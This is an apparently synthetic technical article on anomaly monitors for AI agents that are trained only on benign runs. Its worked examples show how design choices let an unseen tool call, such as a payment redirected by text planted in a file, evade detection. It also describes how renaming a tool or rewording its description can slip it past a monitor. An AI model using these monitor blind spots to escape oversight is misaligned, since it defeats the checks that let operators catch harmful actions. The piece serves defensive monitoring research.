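# How monitors trained only on benign behaviour treat new types of action

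## Benign-only monitors and the kinds of novelty they meet

A benign-only monitor is a program that compares an AI agent's behaviour with a model of normal behaviour, which its builders fitted only to runs they believed harmless. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a file reader, a mail client or a payment service. A run is the complete sequence of actions in one episode of its work, with their arguments and results. The monitor gives each action or run an anomaly score, which rises as the behaviour becomes less similar to the training data, and flags whatever scores above a threshold. Machine-learning researchers also call such monitors one-class detectors.

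Suppose an office assistant has spent three months searching and reading files, and its monitor was trained on several hundred of those runs. The assistant then calls a tool named send_money. The tool was always on its list, but no training run contains a call to it, so the call belongs to an unseen type. The user may have asked the assistant to pay an invoice, or text planted in one of the files may have redirected the payment to another account. The training data contain no payments to compare this one with. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on decisions its builders made, probably without considering payments: how to turn a tool name into numbers, how to combine the scores of many actions, and what to do by default.

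### Why builders leave harmful runs out

Real harmful runs are hard to find. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, so the monitor caught no real examples of the worst behaviour that a team could train on.

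Builders can instead create examples of anomalies, though someone must choose which faults to include. *TrajAD* (2026) notes a lack of datasets contrasting normal and anomalous agent runs, and makes its own by perturbing correct runs and then completing them. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trains its monitor only on benign workflows, argues that anomaly labels are scarce, vary between deployments and omit whatever is missing from the threat catalogue used to produce them. If *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is right that agent systems fail in more varied ways than ordinary software, such a catalogue is also harder to complete for agents.

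*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) defines the task in one-class training as scoring how typical a new input is of samples of safe behaviour, without reference to unsafe behaviour. The idea is much older than language models. COAST's *Intrusion Classification*, a 1999 page from a computer-security group at Purdue University, traces it to a 1987 model by Dorothy Denning. Denning's premise was that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal violations. Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, call the premise largely correct but note that some intrusions stay within normal behaviour and some harmless activity looks like a violation.

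The benign training data has to be clean, because the monitor will learn to treat any attack in it as normal. Ideally the data would also be complete, but Li and Das consider completeness difficult to verify and impossible to guarantee. They describe incomplete normal data as the main cause of false alarms in this type of detector. One of the most obvious gaps is a tool that the agent could have called but never did during the training runs.

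### Five choices in building a monitor

The parts of a benign-only monitor are easy to see in stide, an old and very simple detector that researchers at the University of New Mexico developed to catch break-ins on Unix machines. *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) analyses stide, which works on system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the core of the operating system. Setting up stide requires the same five decisions as building an agent monitor.

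Benign-only monitors differ in how much behaviour they classify at once. Stide slides a fixed-length window, often six system calls long, along the record and checks one window at a time. Among monitors for agents, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) intercepts individual tool calls and blocks any action that falls outside known legitimate executions, while *TraceAegis* (2025) classifies the whole execution path as normal or abnormal. Checking each call allows a monitor to stop a payment before it happens. Checking the whole run provides more context, including patterns that no single call shows, but a monitor that waits for the run to end is too late to stop the payment.

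The encoding is the set of features that the monitor receives in place of the raw record. Stide keeps the name of each call and discards its arguments. *TraceAegis* uses each tool's input and output and the relative order of calls. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) uses features such as duration and token count, together with numerical representations of the text the agents write. For the office assistant, send_money appears as a new symbol if the encoding includes tool names, but a payment may look like any other short call if the encoding consists of durations and token counts.

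Scoring turns the encoded unit into a number. Stide gives a window 0 if its database of normal windows contains an identical one, and 1 if not. Most newer monitors give a graded score, such as the distance from the new run to the nearest cluster of benign runs.

A monitor that scores actions but gives verdicts on whole runs also needs a rule for combining scores. Stide counts the mismatches among the last 20 overlapping windows. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests a monitor that examines a run step by step. It tries three rules for the run result, which use the highest step score, the number of flagged steps, or whether any step is flagged. *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection* (Kumar and Spafford, 1994) describes another rule, a weighted sum of squared abnormality values.

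Suppose an ordinary run has 20 calls that each score 0.1, and another run has 19 such calls plus the unseen payment call, which scores 0.9. The maximum rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and an equally weighted sum of squares rises from 0.20 to 1.00. The average rises only from 0.10 to 0.14, which could easily be within the normal variation between harmless runs. The unseen call can therefore have a large or negligible effect on the verdict, depending on how the monitor combines the scores.

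Last is the threshold. Kumar and Spafford already listed the difficulty of finding the right one among the drawbacks of statistical detection, and a benign-only builder has less to go on than most. With labelled attacks, one could place the threshold where it catches, say, 80% of them. Without attacks, the usual method is to pick the share of benign runs that one is willing to flag, ε, and set the threshold at the (1 − ε) quantile of the benign scores:

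threshold = the score that a share 1 − ε of benign runs do not exceed.

With 1,000 benign runs and ε = 1%, the builder sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 990th as the threshold. If there are no ties, ten runs score above it. This method is attractive because it needs no harmful examples, but the 1% applies only to runs like the thousand used to set the threshold. If none of those runs included a payment, the 1% doesn't estimate how often the monitor will flag harmless runs with payments, and that rate could be anywhere from near zero to 100%.

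### What can be new about an action

Tool names are only one of the things that can differ from the training data. Tan and Maxion use "symbol" for one item in the record, such as the name of a system call, and "foreign symbol" for one that occurs nowhere in the training data. The agent equivalent is an unseen type, such as the first call to send_money. A call to a tool that does not exist is a slightly different case. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against explicit rules, rejects an unknown tool because the call does not fit the agent's declared interface. The payment tool is legitimate, documented and available, so a check of the interface alone would let a well-formed call through.

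A known type of action can also carry unusual arguments. For example, the assistant has called its file reader thousands of times, always on project documents, and now calls it on a file of passwords. In *On the Learning of System Call Attributes for Host Based Anomaly Detection*, Tandon and Chan point out that traditional detectors modelled the sequence of system calls but not their arguments, so they could not detect this kind of change. They report detecting more attacks once they added arguments to the model. A rule can reject malformed arguments, but the password file is harder to catch because its path is valid.

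Familiar actions may also come in an unseen order. *LEANGUARD* gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight before looking up its details. Both actions are routine, but the lookup should have come first. In intrusion detection, this is called a foreign sequence, meaning one that does not occur in the training data. The term also covers sequences that contain a foreign symbol, but Tan and Maxion test only new orders of known symbols, and the contrast between foreign symbols and foreign sequences is most useful in that narrower sense.

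Li and Das give a small example with letters, which can be translated into an agent's actions, with a for searching, b for reading and c for summarising. The training data are the single run abc, and the agent now produces abaa. Every letter in the new run appears in the training data, and so does the pair ab. The pairs ba and aa do not, so they are foreign, as is every longer stretch that contains one of them.

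Detecting a new order depends on how much of the record the monitor compares at once. A monitor would need windows of at least two symbols to flag abaa. Tan and Maxion traced stide's need for windows of six to this effect. In one attack on the Unix mail program sendmail, the shortest foreign sequence was six calls long, and stide gave no response with any shorter window. A foreign symbol can be detected with a window of any length, so an unseen type is the easiest novelty to notice, provided the monitor's encoding includes the type.

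Finally, the agent itself may be new. The company may replace the model behind the assistant, rewrite its instructions or deploy a second assistant in another department. The new version may use only familiar tools with valid arguments and still search twice as often or read files in larger batches. A profile of normal behaviour is specific to the user or agent that produced the data. Kumar and Spafford give the example of two computer users, where a late session is anomalous for the one who works only from nine to five but ordinary for the one who always logs in outside working hours. A new agent, version or tool therefore puts its monitor in a cold start, a period when it has no past behaviour from that source to compare with. These kinds of novelty often arrive together, as when an upgrade brings new tools along with a new model.

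### New and harmful are separate questions

None of this novelty is harmful in itself. Kumar and Spafford sort computer activity into four categories by whether it is intrusive and whether it is anomalous, and they stress that each category has a nonzero probability. The four categories look like this for the office assistant.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | It searches the project folder and reads the report that the user asked about. | It uses its ordinary search and read calls to gather a colleague's salary records for someone with no right to them. |
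| **New** | It calls send_money for the first time, to pay an invoice that the user told it to pay. | It calls send_money for the first time, because text hidden in a file directed it to an outsider's account. |

If everything new were harmful and everything harmful were new, only the top left and bottom right cells would be filled, and detecting novelty would be the same as detecting harm. The top right cell, harmful actions of a familiar type, is a known weakness of all anomaly detection and doesn't involve unseen types. The bottom row does involve them, and there a monitor can err by passing the harmful payment or by flagging the harmless one.

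A designer can choose between default-to-flag and default-to-pass in advance. Under default-to-flag, the monitor flags every action of an unseen type, whatever its other features, so it catches the theft but also stops the invoice payment. Default-to-pass lets both through. The two payments have the same tool name and no history, so a rule that uses only those two facts has to treat them alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the user's request or the origin of the account number.

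### Measuring the errors

The false-positive rate, one of four measures that recur in experiments on these monitors, is the share of benign runs or actions that the monitor flags. Zhang and colleagues' monitor flagged about 5 of 562 benign test runs, a rate of 0.89%.

Precision is the share of flagged runs that are in fact harmful. Unlike the false-positive rate, it depends on how common harmful runs are. If π is the share of runs that are harmful, T the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags and F the false-positive rate, then

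precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

If 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful, a monitor that flags 80% of harmful runs and 20% of benign ones raises 16 true alarms and 196 false ones, so its precision is 16/212, or about 7.5%. If 500 of the runs were harmful, its precision would be 80%.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.879, so the harmful run would score higher in about 88 of 100 such pairs. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. This detector had attacks in its training data, but the same arithmetic applies to a benign-only monitor. AUROC doesn't depend on the attack rate or the threshold,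 but the proportion of false alerts an analyst has to read depends on both.

Abbasi and colleagues define a test set's tool coverage as the share of its tool calls that use a tool found in the benign training data. Coverage can be very low when a monitor moves to a new setting. AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, has 67 tools, and only 7 of them occur in AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset on which they trained their detectors. About 70% of the AgentDojo runs they used contain no tool from AgentDrift. Even high coverage can hide a new kind of action, because every call has the same weight. A run with 49 familiar file searches and one first-ever payment has a coverage of 98%.

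## What benign data alone can and cannot decide

When an agent calls a tool for the first time, its monitor must either flag the call or let it pass, and benign runs alone can't show which is right. To see why, imagine two versions of the company that runs the office assistant. In the invoice world, staff start using send_money only after the monitor's training period, and every call pays a genuine invoice. In the theft world, staff never use the tool, and every call to it results from text that an attacker planted in a file. The argument has four premises:

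- The builders fit the monitor only to benign runs from the training period.
- Those runs are identical in the invoice world and the theft world, since they contain no payments in either.
- The payment call that the monitor later receives also looks the same in both worlds.
- Flagging the call is a mistake in the invoice world, and passing it is a mistake in the theft world.

A fitted monitor depends on its design, its training data and perhaps some random numbers drawn during training. None of these differ between the two worlds, so the monitor flags the call with the same probability p in both. Its error rate on such calls is p in the invoice world, where flagging is the mistake, and 1 − p in the theft world, where passing is the mistake. These rates add up to 1 whether the monitor flags every payment, passes every payment or flags at random, and training on three million runs instead of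 300 doesn't change the sum. The design determines p, so the monitor's response to a first payment is an assumption that its builders made, perhaps without noticing.

One objection is that the calls don't look the same, since a monitor could also check where the account number came from. That might catch the theft, but a genuine invoice is also a file with an account number in it. Another objection is that outside knowledge could rule out one of the worlds, such as a note from the finance department saying that the assistant will start paying invoices in March. Both objections add information that the benign runs lack, so they are consistent with the argument.

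The argument is weaker for tools that benign runs use rarely but steadily. If one harmless run in 1,000 includes a payment, the chance that 300 training runs include no payment is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. With 5,000 runs, it falls below 1%. More data therefore helps with rare tools, but not with tools whose legitimate use begins after training.

### The reference distribution behind a density threshold

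Many monitors flag whatever lies in a region where benign data are sparse. This seems to require no assumption about harmful behaviour, but Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, show that it does require one about anomalies. "Sparse" only has a meaning relative to some other distribution. Let Q be the distribution of benign data and μ a reference distribution that the builder chooses. For a list of tools, the density of Q relative to μ is

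h(x) = Q(x) / μ(x),

which is how many times more often tool x appears in benign data than in the reference. The monitor passes x if h(x) is above some positive level ρ and flags it otherwise. The set of inputs with h(x) > ρ is a density level set.

This rule is identical to the best classifier for a particular labelled problem. Suppose that someone draws an example from Q with probability s and labels it benign, and otherwise draws it from μ and labels it anomalous. By Bayes' rule,

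P(benign | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

The best classifier passes x when this probability exceeds one half, that is, when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If s = 1/(1 + ρ), the right-hand side equals ρ, so the classifier and the density rule agree. Anyone who thresholds a density at ρ is therefore acting as if anomalies came from μ and made up a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the data.

Suppose that 50% of the assistant's benign calls are searches, 40% are reads and 10% are summaries. The table gives h for two references, one that spreads its weight evenly over all four tools and one that spreads it over only the three familiar tools.

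| Tool | Share of benign calls | h, reference includes payments | h, reference omits payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| read | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| summarise | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| send_money | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

With ρ = 0.2, all three familiar tools pass under either reference. If the reference includes payments, even with a weight of one in a million, send_money has a density of zero and the monitor flags it at any positive ρ. If the reference omits them, the density is 0/0 and the data can't determine whether to flag a payment. In a technical remark, Steinwart and colleagues set this ratio to 0, which would flag the payment. Setting it to 1 would pass every payment. The choice is purely a convention, because neither Q nor μ ever produces a payment, so the classifier's error rate is the same either way.

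The analysis also justifies the common trick of generating artificial anomalies and training an ordinary classifier to separate them from the benign data. This works as density detection if the artificial anomalies are drawn from μ. Sampling them uniformly from the assistant's full tool list therefore means choosing to flag unused tools, while only shuffling calls from past runs gives those tools no weight.

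If μ were the true distribution of harmful calls and 1 − s their true share, the density rule would be the best possible detector of harm from single calls. But a builder with only benign data has no data to estimate either. Steinwart and colleagues conclude that in network intrusion detection, where the labels exist but nobody can see them, the user must guess μ and ρ from first principles. They warn that a detector can be close to optimal for the chosen μ and still separate the hidden classes poorly.

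The reference distribution may instead be chosen for convenience. In their own security experiment, on 11,664 hourly records of one computer's network traffic, they used a uniform reference because two of the rival methods assumed one, though they would have preferred a reference that captured some notion of anomalous behaviour. Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates also assume a uniform reference implicitly.

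A builder can avoid choosing ρ by fixing the share of benign data to accept. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) studies the smallest set that contains at least a share α of the benign distribution, where μ measures size. Suppose α = 0.95 and each tool counts as one unit of size. Searches and reads cover only 90% of benign calls, so the set must also include summaries. Adding send_money would increase the size from three to four without covering more benign calls, so the smallest set leaves it out. But if μ assigns payments zero size, the sets with and without send_money are equally small.

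Scott and Nowak point out that the minimum-volume set is also the acceptance region of the most powerful test of the hypothesis that x came from the benign distribution against the alternative that it came from μ. The test rejects a payment because payments occur under μ, which the builder chose, but not under the benign distribution.

More data improves such a detector in a limited sense. The four tools form 16 possible sets. For a finite collection of that size, Scott and Nowak's bound requires about 5,200 independent benign calls to give 95% confidence that the learned set is no larger than the best one and that its benign share falls short of α by at most 0.10. This guarantee concerns only benign calls and the chosen μ, so it would hold equally in the invoice world and the theft world.

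### When learning is possible

Learning theorists have asked more generally when a detector can succeed without examples of what it should detect. They call this task out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that don't come from the training distribution. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove several impossibility theorems and then look for conditions under which learning is possible. They consider pairs of distributions, one for the training data and one for the anomalies. The task is learnable over a collection of such pairs if a single algorithm, trained only on normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on every pair as the training sample grows.

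If the collection contains every possible pair of normal and anomalous distributions, no non-trivial family of detectors can learn the task. Fang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, learning still fails when the two distributions never overlap, for detector families with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. Finite VC dimension is normally enough in ordinary classification, where both classes have examples. They conclude that we should not expect any algorithm to work universally.

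A list of tools is a more favourable case because it is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, proves that with finitely many possible inputs and no overlap between benign and anomalous ones, learning is possible if the family of detectors contains almost every possible rule. For tools, one rule that works is to accept exactly the tools that appear in the training data. As the sample grows, every tool that benign runs use will eventually appear, and any tool still missing is either anomalous or never called.

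That rule is default-to-flag, and the theorem supports it only under two assumptions. One is that future benign runs come from the same distribution as the training runs. This holds in the theft world but not in the invoice world, where staff later begin to make payments. The definition of the task excludes the invoice world, because it counts anything from outside the training distribution as something to detect. The theorem is about recognising calls that differ from the training data, and it gives no reason to think that those calls are harmful.

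The other assumption is that harmful and benign calls never share a type. An assistant that gathers salary records with ordinary search and read calls violates it. Fang and colleagues show that such overlap makes learning impossible for one-class detectors that use neural networks or common scoring functions, if the share of anomalies is unknown. Whether it is best to flag a shared type depends on how often calls of that type are harmful, which a monitor can't learn from benign data alone.

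Their general condition for learning closely resembles the two-worlds argument, because it requires worlds with the same benign data to share a good rule. If there are finitely many possible benign distributions and the inputs are bounded, learning is possible exactly when each benign distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best on benign data and on every anomaly distribution that might accompany it.

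Continuous features, such as durations or numerical representations of text, make the problem even harder. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that for such features, a lack of overlap between benign and anomalous data is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the required sample size may vary between distributions. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a detector that guards against all of them must reject much of the benign data. If a share α of test inputs is anomalous, every learning rule has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some non-overlapping pair. At an anomaly rate of 2%, this minimum is 1.96%, close to the 2% error of a monitor that never flags anything.

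These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that learning becomes possible again when some of the worst cases are ruled out. Suppose the builder knows that every anomaly lies more than a distance τ from every benign input. Then the detector can safely accept everything within τ of a benign training example, and with enough examples these neighbourhoods cover nearly all benign behaviour. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and standard benchmarks have helpful properties like this one. That is plausible for photographs of unrelated subjects, but it would need to be tested separately for an agent's tools, since an attacker has good reason to choose actions that resemble benign ones.

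### What a calibrated false-positive rate promises

A builder may accept all this and still want a guarantee about false alarms. The quantile threshold provides one, and Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out exactly what it covers. The builder trains the monitor on some benign runs and keeps n others aside for calibration. With anomaly scores that are higher for less familiar runs, the conformal p-value of a new run is

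p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

With 999 calibration runs and a threshold of p ≤ 0.01, a monitor flags a new run if at most nine calibration runs score at least as high. The chance of flagging a benign run is then at most 1%, however crude the scoring method, as long as the new run is drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A monitor that assigned scores at random would meet the same guarantee but catch only about 1% of attacks.

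The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate varies from set to set, and Bates and colleagues give its distribution for continuous scores. With 999 calibration runs and a 1% target, there is about a 7% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but they detect fewer anomalies. With 1,000 calibration runs, an ordinary p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.038.

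Neither version covers a harmless tool that the company installs after calibration. Let q be the share of harmless runs that now use the new tool, and g the share of those runs that the monitor flags. If the other runs are unchanged and the monitor flags 1% of them, the new false-positive rate is

F = (1 − q) × 1% + q × g.

If 10% of harmless runs include payments, the false-alarm rate F is 0.9% for a monitor that always passes those runs and 10.9% for one that always flags them. Both monitors could have had a false-alarm rate of 1% during calibration.

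The guarantee covers new types of action that arrive at a steady rate. If four of the 999 calibration runs use a tool absent from the training runs, the calibration scores already reflect that novelty, and roughly the same share of future runs should use tools new to the monitor. The guarantee fails when the rate changes, such as when an administrator installs a payment tool for everyone.

Even a valid p-value only tests whether a run came from the old distribution. Bates and colleagues define an outlier as any run that did not come from it, so flagging a harmless payment from the newly installed tool is correct by their definition. Their false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged cases that came from the old distribution. A monitor could keep that rate below 10% even if every alarm were a harmless payment from the new tool, so the figure does not mean that nine alarms in ten are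 attacks.

### Whether related tools carry information

Many new tools resemble earlier ones. Thousands of calls to read_file in the training data surely provide some evidence about read_calendar, and a monitor that treats every new name as a complete unknown discards that evidence. But the two-worlds argument still applies, because related tools provide the same evidence in both worlds. Comparing send_money with similar tools can change the verdict, but it changes it in the same way in the invoice world and the theft world. Similarity helps only if there is some reason to believe that similar tools are alike in how harmful they are, which would make one of the worlds less likely.

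Garov and Chaudhuri's gap condition makes this belief precise. Suppose an encoding compares the wording of tool descriptions, and the monitor accepts any call within a distance of 0.3 of a benign one. If send_money is 0.2 from send_email, because both descriptions mention sending something to a recipient, the monitor accepts it. This rule is safe only if no harmful call lies within 0.3 of a benign one, but in the theft world one does. Someone who can write a tool's description could also deliberately word it to bring the tool closer to harmless ones.

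Now suppose the encoding records whether a tool changes anything, whether its effects leave the company, and whether anyone can undo them. Then read_calendar lies next to read_file because both only read internal data, which limits the damage a bad call could do by itself. But send_money lies far from every familiar tool because a payment leaves the company and may be irreversible. This encoding gives the builder a reason based on harm to pass the calendar call and flag the payment. It is still fallible, since a calendar can contain secrets.

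Benign runs contain no harmful actions, so they can't confirm that the gap to harmful actions exists. Evidence for it must come from documentation, past incidents or general knowledge of what payments are. A language model that reads the tool's description may supply some of that knowledge from its own training, but a monitor that uses it no longer relies on benign runs alone.

Distance helps least when the harmful and harmless calls are of the same new type. Fang and colleagues distinguish far cases, such as handwritten digits among photographs of objects, from near ones, such as photographs of different but similar objects. They say it is an open question whether near cases can be detected. The genuine and stolen payments are an extreme near case, because an encoding that records only the tools puts them at exactly the same point.

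## How common detectors score an action type they have never seen

An encoding that records only the tool's name puts every first payment at the same point, so the monitor's result depends on how normal the detector scores that point. We can calculate this for most common detectors with a small example. Suppose the office assistant has ten known tools, each making up 10% of the calls in the training data, and an eleventh, send_money, that it has never called. At first, the monitor scores one call at a time using only the tool's name.

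### Turning an unknown name into numbers

One-hot encoding gives each known tool its own column. A search has a 1 in the search column and a 0 in the other nine. The payment tool has no column, so the software needs a rule for it. Scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, raises an error by default. Its "ignore" setting encodes the unknown name as ten zeros. Another setting assigns unknown names to a shared column for infrequent categories, if the builder has set one up.

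An error at least alerts the builder to the new tool, but whether the action is allowed then depends on the surrounding code. If that code catches the error and lets the agent continue, the action passes, as it would under default-to-pass.

A builder can also reserve an eleventh column for unknown tools. It contains 0 for every training call and 1 for the payment.

Neural networks usually represent each known tool by an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and use one shared "unknown" token for all other names. If the training runs contain no unknown names, this token's embedding stays near its random starting value, or shrinks if the builder uses weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling a network's numbers towards zero. Abbasi and colleagues observed this shrinkage in one of their detectors. Suppose the known tools have embeddings of length 1, all at right angles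 to each other, and the unknown token's embedding is at right angles to all of them but has shrunk to length 0.2. The unknown token is then closer to every known tool (a distance of 1.02) than the known tools are to each other (1.41).

Hashing computes a bucket number from each tool's name, so it needs no list of tools. With 64 buckets and ten known tools, the chance that a new tool lands in an occupied bucket is 1 − (63/64)¹⁰, or about 15%. With 40 known tools the chance is 47%, or 4% if there are 1,024 buckets. If send_money shares a bucket with the search tool, the monitor can't tell payments from searches. If it lands in an empty bucket, the effect is the same as with a reserved column. The hash function is fixed, so send_money gets the same bucket on every call, but renaming it to transfer_funds could change the bucket.

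Finally, a language model can convert the tool's name and description into a text embedding, typically a few hundred numbers. Abbasi and colleagues note that a new tool is then an ordinary point in a space the language model already covers. The monitor therefore has no untrained input, and its score for the new tool depends on which known tools have similar descriptions.

Similarity in an embedding may have little to do with the difference that matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and a detector that measured distance in those features had an AUROC of only 0.537. In larger models, keeping only the feature directions that best separated the new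 images from the old ones raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of new images worked less well for others, so choosing them requires examples of what to detect.

A general text encoder surely distinguishes money from email better than that classifier distinguished dogs from cats. The problem of choosing directions is harder to dismiss, because an ordinary distance gives every number in an embedding equal weight. Most of those numbers may reflect topic and wording, and only a few may reflect whether a tool can move money.

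### Why ten zeros can look more normal than any known tool

The unseen tool's all-zero vector differs from each known tool's vector in one column, so it lies at distance 1 from all of them. The vectors of any two known tools differ in two columns, so they lie √2, or about 1.41, apart. The unseen tool is therefore closer to every known tool than the known tools are to each other.

A kernel density detector measures how normal a call is by its average similarity to the training calls. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two calls at distance d is exp(−γd²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. For γ = 1, the averages are:

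- unseen tool: e⁻¹ = 0.368
- each known tool: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × e⁻² = 0.222

A known tool matches only 10% of the training calls exactly and is far from the other 90%, while the unseen payment tool is moderately close to all of them. Any threshold that passes the known tools will therefore also pass the payment. If a column is reserved for unseen tools, the payment is 1.41 from every training call, so its average similarity falls to e⁻² = 0.135 and the detector can flag it.

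The result also depends on γ. With K equally frequent tools, the all-zero vector scores as more normal than the known tools whenever γ is below ln(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten tools and 3.66 for 40. A much narrower kernel, with γ = 5, reverses the order, giving 0.007 for the unseen tool and 0.100 for each known one. A common default sets γ to 1 divided by the product of the number of columns and the variance of their entries. For ten tools, that is 1/(10 × 0.09) = 1.11, well below the 2.20 limit, so the payment passes.

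Even the reserved column can fail if the builder standardises the data, a routine step that subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The columns for known tools have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a difference of 1 becomes 3.33. The reserved column has a standard deviation of 0, and software typically does not divide such a column. The squared distance is then 22.2 between two known tools but 12.1 between the payment and a known tool. At the default γ, now 0.1, the payment has an average similarity of 0.298 and each known tool 0.198, so the payment again looks more normal than the known tools.

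### Drawing a boundary around benign calls

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary instead of a density. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, designed it to find a simple region that a new benign point falls outside with at most a probability chosen by the builder. The decision function is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ,

where k is the kernel, the xᵢ are training calls, and training determines the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. The monitor passes x if f(x) is not negative. The weights add up to 1 in the standard version, and in the example the symmetry between tools gives each known tool a total weight of 0.1. The sum is therefore the same average similarity as before.

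With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, ρ is 0.222 and the known tools lie exactly on the boundary. If the payment is encoded as the all-zero vector, f = 0.368 − 0.222 = 0.146, so it passes with a higher score than any tool in the training data. If it is encoded with a reserved column, f is −0.087 and the monitor flags it.

A linear kernel, which multiplies two vectors column by column and sums the results, gives the opposite result for the all-zero vector. Each known tool scores 0.1 before the offset, ρ is 0.1, and the all-zero vector scores 0, so f = −0.1. This happens because a one-class SVM separates the training data from the origin, which is the all-zero vector when the kernel is linear.

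Support vector data description, a close relative of the one-class SVM, encloses the benign data in the smallest possible sphere, sometimes leaving out a few points. In the example, the sphere's centre has 0.1 in every column and the radius is √0.9 = 0.949. The all-zero vector is √0.1 = 0.316 from the centre, well inside the sphere. With a reserved column, a payment's vector is √1.1 = 1.049 from the centre, just outside. Under the "ignore" encoding rule, the linear one-class SVM therefore flags every payment and the sphere passes them all, even though both were trained on the same ten vectors.

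### Distance to the nearest benign call

A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the closest training call as its anomaly score. Every known tool scores 0, the all-zero vector scores 1, and a payment in a reserved column scores 1.41. This method detects the all-zero vector because it ignores a call's average distance to the training data.

Real calls also differ in their arguments and timing. Suppose this variation gives harmless calls nearest-neighbour distances of up to 0.5, and the builder sets the threshold at 0.5. The monitor still flags the payment under either one-hot encoding. Under a text embedding, it could let the payment through, as in the earlier case where send_money lay close to send_email.

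Many builders use the distance to, say, the fifth-nearest neighbour, so that a single odd training call has less influence. Suppose one more known tool has only three training calls. A new call to it has three neighbours at distance 0 and its fifth at 1.41, while an all-zero payment has its fifth neighbour at 1. A threshold high enough to pass the rare tool therefore also passes the payment. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors, but the all-zero vector has no direction. The formula becomes 0/0, so whether the payment is flagged depends on how the software handles that case.

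Learned encodings can improve or worsen the ranking. *TRACE* (Johns, 2026) describes a detector that learns embeddings of benign system-activity graphs and scores new graphs by their distance from the benign ones. Johns compared it with GraphCL, which also learned only from benign graphs. The comparison used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. TRACE scored higher on the StreamSpot dataset (0.923 against 0.450) but lower on GraSec-IoT (0.790 against 0.975). Johns set the thresholds using labelled attacks, which someone with only benign data wouldn't have.

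### Isolation forests never use a constant column

An isolation forest flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. Each tree takes a random sample, often 256 calls, picks a random column and splits the sample at a random value between that column's minimum and maximum. It keeps splitting the resulting groups until each call is alone, the calls in a group are identical, or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual calls tend to need fewer splits. If h is a call's average path length across the trees, its anomaly score is

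s = 2^(−h / c(n)),

where c(n) is the path length expected for a sample of n, about 10.2 for 256 calls.

In the example, a split on the search column separates the searches from the other calls. The all-zero vector has a 0 in that column, so it stays with the other calls, as it does at every later split. It therefore follows the longest path in every tree. With a depth limit of eight, the unseen tool goes through eight splits, while known tools go through 5.2 on average. After the algorithm adds a correction for groups it leaves unsplit, the anomaly score is about 0.36 for the unseen tool and 0.47 for an average known tool, so the payment looks less anomalous than most familiar calls.

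A reserved column does not help here, because it contains only zeros during training. Some software skips constant columns when choosing a split. In the original algorithm, a tree could select the column, but the only possible split value would be 0. The test "less than 0" sends both 0 and 1 down the same branch, so it can't distinguish the payment from other actions. Adding trees wouldn't help, since none could use the column to separate them.

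Some implementations accept tool names directly instead of one-hot columns. *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (Cortes, 2024), the manual for the isotree software package, describes several rules for new categories. By default, each split on a category sends one known category down one branch and all others down the second. A new tool goes down the second branch, as the all-zero vector does.

The package can also split categories into two groups, and the builder chooses how to handle new ones. One option follows both branches and weights the results by the share of training data in each. Another sends a new category down the branch with fewer training calls, which will often make it look more anomalous. A third assigns it to a branch at random, and Cortes warns that the results may then change with the order of the rows or when predictions run in parallel. The same payment could therefore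 get different scores on two occasions.

### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

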